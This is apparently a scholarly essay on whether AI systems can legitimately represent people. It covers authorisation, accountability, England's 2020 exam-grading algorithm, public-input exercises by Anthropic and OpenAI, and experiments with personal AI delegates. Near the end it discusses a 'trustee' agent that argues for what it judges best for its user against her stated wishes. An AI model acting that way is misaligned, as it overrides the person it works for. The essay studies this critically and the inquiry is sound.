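Mansbridge's gyroscopic representation still involves authorisation, though it may seem a better model for AI. A gyroscopic representative follows her own principles and common sense, and does not make promises to voters or adjust her behaviour to please them. A developer could similarly train a system to have stable values and say that people can predict what it will do. But voters choose a gyroscopic politician because they expect to approve of what her principles lead her to do, an idea that Mansbridge's selection model develops. They also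 expect her to stay much the same, whereas a supplier can change a system's behaviour overnight with an update.

Philip Pettit distinguishes responsive representation, in which representatives' views follow those of the people, from indicative representation, in which representatives' views are evidence of what the people think or would think. Indicative representation depends less on people choosing their representatives. A random sample is indicative because its members resemble the population. If they change their minds after hearing evidence, there is reason to expect that others would too.

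Pettit's example is the Citizens' Assembly that the Canadian province of British Columbia set up in 2004 to review its voting system. Officials selected 160 members largely at random, with equal numbers of men and women from every electoral district and two Indigenous members. Voters did not elect any of them. After almost a year, the assembly recommended a new system. In a 2005 referendum, the proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote but needed 60, so the province kept the old system.

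Random selection gives indicative representation its mathematical support. If a city draws 400 welfare recipients at random and 60 per cent of them oppose home visits, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the city can be confident that a majority of all recipients opposes the visits.

Asking a language model 400 times does not have the same value, because the answers sample the model's outputs rather than people's opinions. Suppose that 60 per cent of recipients oppose home visits, but the model gives a negative answer only 45 per cent of the time. Running it 10,000 times could reduce the margin of error to about one percentage point. The city would then know very accurately how the model tends to answer, but it would be confident in an estimate of recipients' opposition that was about 15 percentage points too low.

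A developer could test the model's answers against those of a real sample of recipients and correct it. If the match were close, the model might be a useful guide on similar questions for a while. But the evidence that it resembled recipients would still come from the people sampled, and somebody would have to ask them again when circumstances changed.

### Whether acceptance can be manufactured

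One objection to theories based on acceptance is that people can be led to accept almost anything. If those who claim to represent a constituency help to create it, a skilful claimant might create one that accepts him. Saward quotes the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought it about as true that a spokesperson creates the group as that the group creates the spokesperson, and who wrote of a "usurpatory ventriloquism" in speaking for others.

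Chatbots could make this easier. Vuković notes that they can talk to people one by one and adapt their language and style to each person, which helps to create a feeling of closeness. Suppose a company that owns 5,000 flats gives its tenants an app that answers questions about repairs. The company designs it to also mention rents, and to tell each tenant whatever is most likely to make the latest increase seem fair to her. After a year, 80 per cent of tenants say that the app speaks for them, and the company presents it to the rent tribunal as the tenants' voice. Nobody threatened the tenants, but it would be naive to conclude from their acceptance alone that the app represents them.

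Lisa Disch replies to this kind of worry in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). She accepts that representatives shape the preferences they then respond to, and draws on research into how people form opinions from what parties and leaders tell them. But since people have no political preferences formed free of such influence, she does not conclude that democratic representation is a sham.

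Campaigns against sexual harassment illustrate her point. The term came into use only in the mid-1970s, so before then few women could have said that they wanted a law against it. Campaigners partly created the group they spoke for by giving women a name for what had happened to them and showing them that it had happened to others. A rule that disqualified all representatives who had shaped their constituencies would disqualify these campaigners as well as the landlord's app.

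Disch proposes judging a process of representation by its reflexivity, meaning how far it prompts the people represented to raise objections, including ones they have not yet put into words. The app does badly by this standard. Each tenant sees only her own messages, so tenants cannot compare them and see that the company is telling a pensioner one thing and a student another. A tenants' union has no chance to reply, and nobody learns what the app tells the tribunal until the hearing. The company could publish the app's statements to the tribunal in advance, let the union answer them in the app, and stop adjusting the messages about rent. If 80 per cent of tenants still accepted the app after that, their acceptance would be much better evidence.

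This only partly answers the objection. Disch gives a reason to discount acceptance when people have had few chances to refuse, and Saward includes reflexivity among his conditions. But neither can say exactly how much opposition a process must invite before acceptance counts. An organiser can also invite objections and then override them, as Amsterdam did when the Participation Council opposed Smart Check.

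### Speaking for people and binding them

In 1895 Booker T. Washington, a Black educator, spoke to Black and white southerners in Atlanta. He called agitation for social equality "the extremest folly" and promised white southerners the patient help of Black Americans. Many people treated him as speaking for Black Americans, including President Theodore Roosevelt and even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his main critics. On Salkin's account, being treated this way was enough to make Washington an informal representative of Black Americans.

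For Salkin, a representative needs a group's authorisation to make concessions on its behalf. Authorisation also gives her more discretion, and may entitle her to criticise members who do not keep a commitment she has made for them. If Black Americans had not authorised Washington, he could describe what he thought they would do, but he could not make a promise for them. A Black Georgian who went on demanding equality was therefore not breaking her word.

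Many forms of speech need no mandate. A neighbour can tell the council that cars go too fast, and if she exaggerates, others can correct her. But if she offers to give up the street's parking spaces in return for a speed limit, she needs the other residents' agreement, because the spaces belong to them. Similarly, the members of the assembly in British Columbia recommended an electoral system, and the voters decided whether to adopt it.

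The distinction supports part of what Lazar and Manuali recommend for language models. They want to keep the models out of formal democratic decisions, but think the models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people argue and form opinions. A model that helps a tenant write a clear complaint, or summarises the main arguments over rents, does not commit anyone to anything.

Speaking for people may have requirements of its own, and binding them does not always require a mandate from them. A guardian can sign a contract for a child, and a parliament binds residents who could not vote for it. Their authority comes from the law, and whether it is justified depends on more than the consent of the person bound. The democratic claim about mandates is narrower, namely that a representative who makes commitments in the name of competent adults needs authority that can be traced to those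 adults in some way.

Speech can also have effects that people cannot easily escape. If the official closes the benefits counter because of a model's statement that older recipients would not mind, those recipients have not legally conceded anything, but they still lose the counter. The model may also take the place of someone better qualified to speak. The journalist George Monbiot made this complaint about Bono, citing activists in rich and poor countries who said that world leaders treated him as the voice of the poor and so did not invite the poor to speak. A model is cheaper to consult than Bono and always available, so officials would be more tempted to consult it instead of the people affected.

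Even without a mandate, the official could protect against this by publishing the model's answer before acting on it, asking recipients whether it is right, and keeping the counter open until they have replied. He would then be using the model to prepare for hearing from them. But if he asks the model whether recipients would accept longer waits in exchange for fewer home visits, he cannot properly record its "yes" as their agreement. They may be willing to accept that exchange, but neither he nor the model has the power to accept it for them.

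## Accountability to the people affected

If an official records a model's "yes" as the agreement of older benefit recipients, those recipients may object when they find out. They can ask him why he treated the answer as theirs and try to get his decision reversed. Approval procedures mostly finish before anyone can do this. Several theorists hold that whether an official represents people depends largely on how he responds to such challenges.

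### Why representation takes time

Hanna Pitkin's own account defines representation as acting in the interest of the represented in a manner responsive to them. She requires the representative to use judgement and the represented to be capable of judging for themselves, so taking care of someone helpless does not count as representation. Since both sides can think for themselves, they may disagree. Pitkin says this should not normally happen, and that when it does, the representative owes the represented a good explanation, in terms of their interest, for going against their wishes.

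Suppose a union negotiator accepts a smaller pay rise than her members wanted because she has learned that the company is nearly bankrupt. If she shows them the accounts, she is still representing them, even if some remain angry. If she gives no reason and accepts less than they want again in each of the next two years, she has stopped representing them in Pitkin's sense, even though she was elected in the same way in both cases.

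Pitkin requires "a constant condition of responsiveness", meaning that the representative is ready to respond if the members speak up. She does not expect representatives to be responding all the time, as the members may say nothing for years.

Before approving a system, a regulator could confirm that an agency has a complaints office, a deadline for replies and staff who can change the model. This would be useful evidence of readiness, but the office will still need staff and money next year, and a director willing to accept a complaint that is expensive to put right. An inspector visiting Amsterdam in late 2021 would have found officials meeting regularly with the Participation Council. The following March, the council asked the city to abandon Smart Check, and only then did it become clear how little weight a complete refusal carried.

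In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Iris Marion Young argued that representation moves over time between authorisation and accountability, and that each should bear traces of the other. When constituents choose a representative, they discuss what they expect of her. When she acts, she should remember that discussion and anticipate having to explain herself. What constituents learn from her explanation affects what they ask for next.

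For example, a claimants' forum might agree to a fraud model on condition that nobody loses payments during an investigation. On Young's account, the agency should report back a year later on how many people lost payments anyway, and the forum should be able to change its terms. Young thought that most democracies were weaker at accountability than at authorisation, because re-election was often their only form of accountability. She suggested separate procedures, such as citizen review boards and public hearings after a policy has taken effect. An agency that renews a model's licence every year without hearing from the people the model has scored would be repeating the authorisation without any accountability to them.

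### Who can answer, and to whom

An AI system, the organisation that operates it and the official who approved it differ in whether they can explain their conduct and whether anyone can punish or remove them.

An AI system can supply some of the information needed for an explanation. Smart Check's design, for instance, let the city see what had raised an applicant's score. But an applicant might accept that a previous spell on benefits had raised her score and still want to know why the city treated it as a reason for suspicion. The people who chose the variables owe her that answer. A chatbot could write a plausible defence of their choice, but it would be the city's explanation only if the city endorsed it. A chatbot's account of its own output may also bear little relation to how it produced that output.

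The threat of removal can make a human official behave better, and removing her protects people from what she would have done next. Switching off a program provides only the protection. Developers can use rewards and penalties to train a system, but this is a way of building it and does not hold it responsible for anything. The protection gives people good reason to want the power to remove a system, even though removing it would not punish it.

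The operator can be held accountable in both ways. An agency can explain why it uses a model, pay compensation and lose its powers, and its managers can lose their jobs. A software supplier can also be held accountable in both ways, although it usually owes its contractual duties to the agency.

The approving official can explain what evidence she saw and why she found it good enough, and her superiors can discipline her if she was careless. But she answers only for the approval, so if she approved a system on good evidence and the agency then ignored two years of complaints about it, most of the blame belongs to the agency.

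Engin and colleagues argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, however capable algorithmic systems become. They call this the "non-delegable core" and base it on the accountability that any use of governing authority requires. A patient may care more about getting the right diagnosis than about having someone to blame for a wrong one, but she can usually refuse treatment or ask another doctor. A welfare applicant has a greater need for an answerable human because she cannot take her application to a different state. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes the danger as "governance by no one", in which power has no identifiable author and nobody properly reconsiders its decisions.

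An operator can be highly accountable without being accountable to the people it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists seven mechanisms that Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified for constraining international organisations. With a city's welfare model, a manager can discipline staff (hierarchical accountability), a national authority can supervise the city, a ministry can withhold funds, other cities can criticise its methods, and the press can damage its reputation. Market accountability does not help an applicant, since she cannot apply elsewhere. She can go to court, but only if she knows about the model and has a right that a court will enforce. Most of these mechanisms can work without anyone speaking to an applicant.

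### Selection instead of policing

Jane Mansbridge's selection model offers perhaps the best theoretical argument for relying on approval in advance. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) observes that demands for accountability usually assume that a representative's aims conflict with those of her constituents, who must then monitor her and punish her when she acts against their wishes. Constituents can avoid most of this monitoring and punishment if they choose someone who already shares their aims and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty.

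Mansbridge thinks selection is efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. An AI agent that handles thousands of cases a day meets all three conditions. Reviewing each case would cancel most of the savings, and writing a rule for every situation would remove the flexibility that made the agent useful. So it seems sensible to put the effort into testing agents beforehand and licensing only those whose aims match the public's.

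But a licensing agency would choose in place of Mansbridge's constituents, and its tests usually cover accuracy, security and discrimination. A fraud model could pass them all and still be designed to serve the welfare department's aims rather than the claimants'. Even a regulator that wanted to test for shared aims would first have to learn from claimants what their aims are.

The model also depends on a representative having her own reasons for doing what constituents want. An environmentalist who wins a seat presumably cared about rivers before she stood for election and would still care if she lost the seat. Any aims an AI agent has come from the company that trained it, and the company can change them. Constituents would therefore need to judge the company's motives as well as the system's behaviour.

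Verifying that a system pursues what claimants want is difficult too, and updates make it harder. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 systems submitted for a licence do so, and a test passes 95 per cent of these and 20 per cent of the others. Then 665 good systems and 60 bad ones get a licence, so a licensed system has about a 92 per cent chance of being good. If the supplier updates it every month, and each update has a 5 per cent chance of permanently making a good system bad, the chance that it is still good after a year is 0.92 × 0.95¹², or about 50 per cent.

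These numbers are invented, but they show why a licence would need to expire or to cover updates. The EU's AI Act will require a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The exemption is reasonable for minor adjustments, but it relies on the provider correctly foreseeing what the changes would do.

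Mansbridge puts selection at the core and sanctions at the periphery, but she does not think selection is enough. Representatives still owe explanations, which take two forms. In narrative accountability the explanation goes only one way, as when the US Supreme Court publishes its opinions. In deliberative accountability both sides ask and answer questions, partly to find out whether they still agree. An agency that licensed a model and gave no further explanation would therefore have adopted only part of her proposal. If it met claimants every few months to discuss what the model had done, it would come much closer to the full proposal, but the meetings would then provide some of the accountability that the licence was supposed to make unnecessary.

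### Taking authority back

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal give approval a larger role, as long as it connects to the people affected. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between "Governance of AI" and "Governance by AI"* (2023), they distinguish two kinds of body. Citizens directly authorise an "authorized entity", such as a parliament, to set society's goals. A "mandated entity", such as a benefits office, gets its power from an authorised entity and works within the limits it sets. They think an AI system might become a mandated entity, for instance by helping to decide welfare applications under an existing law. They do not think it could legitimately be an authorised entity, even if it made better decisions, because people who must live under rules should have the chance to take part as equals in making them.

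One objection is that citizens could authorise an AI system to decide for them, as they authorise members of parliament. One reply is that this treats the agenda as already settled, when people should decide it together. That reply seems too quick, since voters also leave much of the agenda to members of parliament. A better reason to distinguish members from an AI system may be that members are citizens themselves, live under the laws they pass and must win re-election to keep their seats.

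In *The Artificial Voter*, which asks when an AI system should have a vote, Lebrun says that Erman and Furendal also think legitimacy requires accountability through rights to revocation and justification. If people could never withdraw an authorisation, a decision they made years ago would bind them, along with others who were too young to take part in it. But a right to withdraw it would be of little use if nobody had to tell them what had happened under it. Lazar calls for public explanations for a similar reason, and adds that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a government can improve its explanations without making them perfect.

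Critics could object that judges with lifetime appointments seem legitimate even though voters cannot remove them. But these judges give reasons for their rulings, and the people can change the constitution under which they serve. A right to revocation also has to be collective in most cases, because nobody would pay tax if each taxpayer could withdraw the tax office's authority over her. Claimants who are a minority could therefore share the public's right to revocation but never have the votes to use it. The right to justification avoids this problem because an agency can owe each person an explanation.

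Revoking an AI system's authority also requires another way to do its work. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check because it still employed caseworkers who knew how to screen applications. If it had dismissed them five years earlier, its residents would still have had the right to stop using the model, but no practical way to do so.

Philip Pettit's view that citizens should have equal influence over government offers more to minorities. He compares the people to authors, who act collectively through elections, and to editors, who have the right to contest particular decisions. A claimant outvoted on a welfare model could still challenge it before a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman, who would have to consider her argument rather than count her supporters.

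People are also unequally able to contest decisions. If a model wrongly refuses payments to 1,000 people and 50 of them appeal and win, the other 950 remain without the money, and they are probably the people who find forms and deadlines hardest. After the first successful appeal, an agency that took equal control seriously would look for everyone else affected by the same error. It would also fund advisers for people who could not manage an appeal alone.

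Instead of waiting for objections, an agency could ask a language model how claimants would react to each proposed rule and then drop the unpopular ones. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedures people use to find it. They think AI summaries of public opinion can help a community understand itself, but that the community should question these summaries periodically and not use them to make binding decisions. A claimant who says the prediction is wrong about her has to be able to affect the outcome. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise holds that an AI system's delegated legitimacy remains fragile unless institutions outside the system give people ways to get a remedy.

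Being accountable to people in this way does not mean representing them. A restaurant has to answer to food inspectors and to customers who fall ill, but it does not act in their name. Erman and Furendal make a similar point in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* about companies that take part in negotiations on AI rules. Such companies may strengthen accountability and transparency. But nobody has authorised them to decide for others, so they represent only themselves, even if they pass on citizens' concerns.

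### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. Students would instead receive the grades they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) by Ofqual, the exams regulator. The grades mattered most urgently to A-level students, who are usually 18 and need particular grades to take up their university places.

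On 31 March, Williamson issued a formal direction under a 2009 education act (collected in *Direction issued to the Chief Regulator of Ofqual*, 2020), asking Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that grades were distributed much as in previous years. Teachers tend to be optimistic about their students, so following the direction meant that somebody would have to lower many of the grades they proposed.

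In April, before settling on a final model, Ofqual held a two-week public consultation, which received more than 12,000 responses. It asked about principles, such as whether to allow for schools whose results had been improving, which Ofqual decided not to do. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts to help, but refused Ofqual's condition that they sign a non-disclosure agreement. On 21 July Ofqual presented details of the model and an early analysis of its effects on different groups in a webinar, which it describes in *Reflections on the Summer Symposium* (2020). It published the full technical report on results day.

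For most large classes, the model began with the grades that a school's students had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. With complete records, the calculation was roughly:

share of students at a grade = past share + (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

Suppose that 12 per cent of a school's past students got an A in chemistry. Their earlier exam results would have predicted 20 per cent, and the earlier results of this year's 25 students predict 28 per cent. The share of As this year is then 12 + (28 − 20) = 20 per cent, or five students. The top five in the teachers' ranking get an A and the sixth gets a B, even if her teachers proposed an A and she would have earned one in the exam. For classes of about five or fewer, Ofqual used the teachers' grades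 alone, and it gave them some weight in slightly larger classes. This tended to help private schools, which have more small classes.

Exam boards lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades in the A-level results released on 13 August, according to Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020). They lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade and 3.3 per cent by two. More than a third of sixth-form college principals said the results bore little or no resemblance to previous years, even though continuity was the aim. Across England, however, results were slightly more generous overall than in 2019, with the share of A and A* grades rising from 25.2 to 27.6 per cent.

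People also disagreed about whether poorer students had suffered more. Carr (*A-level results 2020*, 2020) reported that their grades had fallen by a larger margin than those of better-off students, although Ofqual said it had found no evidence of bias. In *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), Ofqual replied that adjustments were similar overall but varied by grade. Better-off students had lost more at A and A*, while poorer students had lost more at lower grades. Both claims can be true because the answer depends on which grades are compared.

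A student who thought her grade was wrong had to rely on her school to appeal, and the school could do so mainly if someone had made a mistake or used the wrong data. On results day, Education Secretary Williamson wrote to Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, that his overriding priority had been for students to get grades that reflected the work they had put in (*Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, 2020). The sixth chemistry student could fairly reply that her grade reflected the work of earlier students at her school.

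Students protested outside the Department for Education and elsewhere, lawyers prepared court cases, and governing-party MPs complained. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system on 11 August. England did the same on 17 August, and students received the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38 per cent.

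### Who represented the students

Unlike Robodebt, the grading scheme had a sound chain of delegation. Voters elected a parliament, a minister with parliament's confidence used a statutory power, and an independent regulator followed his direction. If the state acts in citizens' names when it awards grades, it did so here. But it was also acting for employers, universities and students in other years, who all had an interest in grades keeping their value. The direction gave great weight to that interest, which limited how far the scheme could meet an individual student's claim to an accurate grade.

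The algorithm itself, like Smart Check, represented people only by portraying them.

The consultation gave people a chance to influence the scheme, but its timing limited how they could use it, because in April no student knew whether her grades would fall. The people with the most serious complaint could not be identified as a group until results day, more than three months after the consultation ended.

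The students who protested were probably representatives in Wendy Salkin's informal sense. Nobody had elected them, but journalists and politicians treated them as speaking for students whose grades had fallen. They had less claim to speak for the following year's applicants, who would compete for university places with students who had postponed theirs. Members of parliament represented their constituents in the ordinary way when they took up their complaints.

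On Pitkin's account, the government came closest to representing the students when it changed its mind, because their wishes then altered what it did. The students had a free press, courts and members of parliament who wanted to keep their seats, so the pressure came partly through regular institutions. This helps answer a sceptic, who could say that the government was simply frightened and that dictators give in to crowds too. But a student had no regular way to challenge her own grade, and had to rely on the outcry being large enough to change everybody's.

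Accountability afterwards was uneven. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had done much of what Williamson's direction required. Sally Collier resigned in August, and the department's most senior civil servant lost his job. Williamson remained education secretary for another year. In *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (December 2020), Ofqual announced three reports on how the grading had worked and stressed the need to be transparent and learn lessons. By then, most students who had gone to university that year were finishing their first term.

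## Public input and personal AI delegates

The students whose grades fell in 2020 could organise only after they saw their results. Affected people can have an earlier say if they help write the rules an AI system follows, or if each of them has an AI agent to speak for them when a group makes a decision. Some of the affected people do the authorising under these procedures, so the procedures are more likely than a licence or an official's signature to produce a mandate.

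### Anthropic's public constitution

The AI company Anthropic developed constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write a list of principles, the constitution. During training, the model revises its answers to fit the principles, and a model also uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Anthropic acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers mainly decided AI models' values, and that the public had little opportunity to contribute.

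In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the two organisations sought a sample roughly matching the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

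The organisers then had to decide which statements had enough support. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and the organisers scored each statement by roughly multiplying together the share of each group that agreed. Suppose there are two groups, one three times as large as the other, and 95 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one agree with a statement. About 81 per cent of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement that 65 per cent of each group supports scores higher, at about 0.42. This method protects smaller groups and may well be fairer than a simple count, but the organisers, rather than the participants, chose it.

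About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public version with one trained on Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

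The participants had written rules for an experimental model, and Anthropic could adopt as many or as few of them as it liked. In March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution that it published in January 2026.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

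OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted to consider much broader public input in future. That August it reported on a fuller exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025). The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

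Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and explained their ranking. They did not read the Model Spec. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

The agreement may overstate public support for the Spec. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and it thinks this probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the text.

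The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed changes in two ways, one automated and one led by a researcher. The researcher's method picked up subtleties that the automated one missed, such as how participants wanted a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

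OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and setting the rest aside. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, says that the company changed its guidance on political content for broad audiences but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults or political content tailored to particular people.

There was a reasonable argument for caution, since people who rank answers to a single prompt have no reason to consider what would happen if a model wrote persuasive messages for millions of voters. But the reviewers could have explained this risk to the participants and asked them again. Instead, OpenAI itself weighed the evidence the participants had already supplied.

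OpenAI listed as a limitation that a largely automated process might not offer enough legitimacy. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that would help keep humanity in control of AI. Feedback can inform a company that is willing to listen, but it gives the public control only if the company has to act on it.

### Abiri's proposal and Farrell's criticism

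In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the public in each jurisdiction, rather than AI companies, draft an AI constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it when training every frontier model (the most capable kind) that operates there, whether a government or a private company runs the model. He also proposes AI courts, which would decide concrete cases to show developers what the principles require.

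Abiri thinks AI systems lack legitimacy for two reasons. The first is the opacity deficit, which means that people cannot follow how a system reaches its decisions. A written constitution helps somewhat because people can debate its principles, but it does not explain why a system rejected a particular applicant. The second is the political community deficit, which means that a system's rules do not come from the shared life and arguments of the people they govern. A company's constitution does little about this, even if its principles are good, because the company is asking everyone to trust it with political choices.

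The political scientist Henry Farrell is more sceptical about efforts to make AI democratic. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, he discusses OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democratic input. OpenAI said the results were not meant to be binding for the time being, and proposed questions such as how a chatbot should present disputed views. Farrell notes that companies find such questions a nuisance, and that OpenAI avoided questions that matter to companies' profits, such as who decides when to release a new model and who gets the money.

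Farrell uses Hanna Pitkin's work to argue that a sample resembling the public provides information about what the public thinks, but nobody outside the sample has authorised its members to decide anything, and they do not report back to anyone. The group has probably dispersed before other citizens can complain about its conclusions. He thinks many of the people who organise these exercises sincerely believe in them, and that engineers may find it natural to treat democracy as a problem of measuring opinion accurately. But a company can gain some democratic legitimacy this way without giving up any power.

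Abiri's proposal meets part of this criticism, because developers would have to obey the constitution. It answers the rest less well, because he uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is being exercised rightfully. A well-publicised drafting process could create that belief even if officials wrote most of the text and citizens had no way to amend it later, which is close to what Farrell fears. A public constitution would therefore need an amendment procedure that citizens could start and a regulator that had to act on violations.

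Even a constitution with both would not make the models represent the public, and neither would a licence. For example, an insurer's claims model could follow a constitution that policyholders helped write and still work for the insurer.

### How Habermolt works

Personal AI delegates give each person an agent of her own, rather than a small part in writing one set of rules. Low and Duys describe Habermolt in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, published in July 2026. They built it during a research fellowship and call it the first public platform for deliberation through such agents.

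The process has four steps:

1. The agent interviews its user and stores what it learns. On a schedule that the user sets, it looks through open deliberations and joins those on which it is confident it can represent her.
2. Agents propose joint statements that might bring the different views together.
3. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the platform's algorithm selects a winner.
4. The user can come back and edit the opinions and statements that her agent produced. The platform then immediately recalculates the result.

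Each step can distort what a person thinks. One deliberation concerned a social media ban for children under 15. A father will lean towards a ban if the agent begins by asking how worried he is about children's mental health, and against one if it begins by asking whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The agent also decides which of his remarks to store and how to interpret the vague ones.

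A different problem with the ranking is that the algorithm always produces a winner, and a statement can win most easily by saying little that anybody could object to. The team that ran the 2026 experiment described below saw the same thing in a simulation where AI agents wrote rules for swarms of other agents. In 1,000 deliberations, the agents finished at the earliest possible point because they already agreed. The team then changed the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority means less for another.

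Low and Duys first saw revision as a minor feature but now consider it the most important. They found that getting people to return was at least as hard as learning their views or combining them fairly. People have little reason to check an agent if the deliberation will not change anything. One remedy they tried was an email showing the user which of her agent's positions it predicted she was most likely to disagree with.

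If a user never returns to her agent, it increasingly reflects the company that built the underlying model. When thousands of people use the same model and few correct it, the platform could appear to contain thousands of independent voices while repeating the habits of that one model. The authors therefore want agents to recognise when they are only guessing.

### An experiment with 746 participants

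Habermolt shows that people can run such a process, but it does not compare it with the alternatives. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that did, with the hypotheses recorded beforehand. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, recruited Americans through an online platform with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. After they excluded people who failed an attention check, 746 participants remained.

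Each participant divided a budget among four priorities in AI policy, using three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, she debated with four AI agents that played other people, while another AI system drafted the budget.
- In representation by agents, an AI agent interviewed her and then took her place in the debate.
- With a single AI, one system interviewed her and wrote the budget alone, also using mock interviews with four invented people.

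On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, representation by agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The table shows the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Agents over single AI | Direct discussion over single AI | Direct discussion over agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction when comparing all three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
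| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | No significant difference |

The researchers report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The first figure matches the questionnaire results (0.26 ÷ 0.38). The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for participants' comparisons of all three processes, and 40 per cent for their ratings during each process. Agents did better than the single AI on every measure, but how close they came to direct participation depends on the measure used.

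Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately, but some disliked the experience. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and another felt that a short interview had left them with no influence over the discussion. However, some found it hard to keep up with the AI systems when taking part themselves, which is a good reason to want an agent.

Participants in the experiment did not debate with other humans. When asked to imagine doing so, they were evenly split over whether they would prefer that or an agent. The budgets also had no effect on anyone, so participants had little to lose if an agent misjudged them. The results show that people can find representation by an agent fair, but a process can seem fair without giving people control.

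The researchers also ran 5,947 deliberations among agents that represented invented people. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one she wanted. For example, if she wanted to divide the money among four priorities at 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group gave each 25 per cent, the match was 80 points out of 100, because a fifth of the money went somewhere she did not want it.

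A person had more influence if she told her agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state her preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. None of these factors depends on how many people share a view or how strong their reasons are. If only some users learn how to instruct their agents, or only some can afford the more persuasive model, people with equal numbers of delegates will not have equal influence. In the human experiment, 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

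### Delegates and trustees

In the older and narrower sense used in political theory, a delegate acts as her constituents would, while a trustee follows her own judgement of what is best. Edmund Burke defended trusteeship to the electors of Bristol in 1774, saying that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He gave up his campaign for re-election there in 1780 because he expected to lose.

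A personal AI agent could act as a delegate or as a trustee. If its user wants lower fuel taxes, a delegate would ask for them. A trustee might conclude that she would be better off in 20 years with higher fuel taxes, and argue for those instead.

*From Delegates to Trustees* tested how much difference this makes. The researchers had a language model write biographies of 100 invented American voters. In the delegate condition, four models predicted how each voter would vote on various policies. In the trustee condition, the models estimated how well each voter would fare if she voted yes or no, and the researchers combined the estimates using different weights for the short and long term.

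In one version, the model gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The total for an option was:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts. Suppose the scores for "yes" are 40, 45, 55, 65, 75 and 80, and those for "no" are 60, 58, 50, 45, 40 and 35. If α is 0.3, "no" wins by about 84 to 61. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 360 to 288. Because the voter and the forecasts are the same in both cases, whoever sets α decides how she votes.

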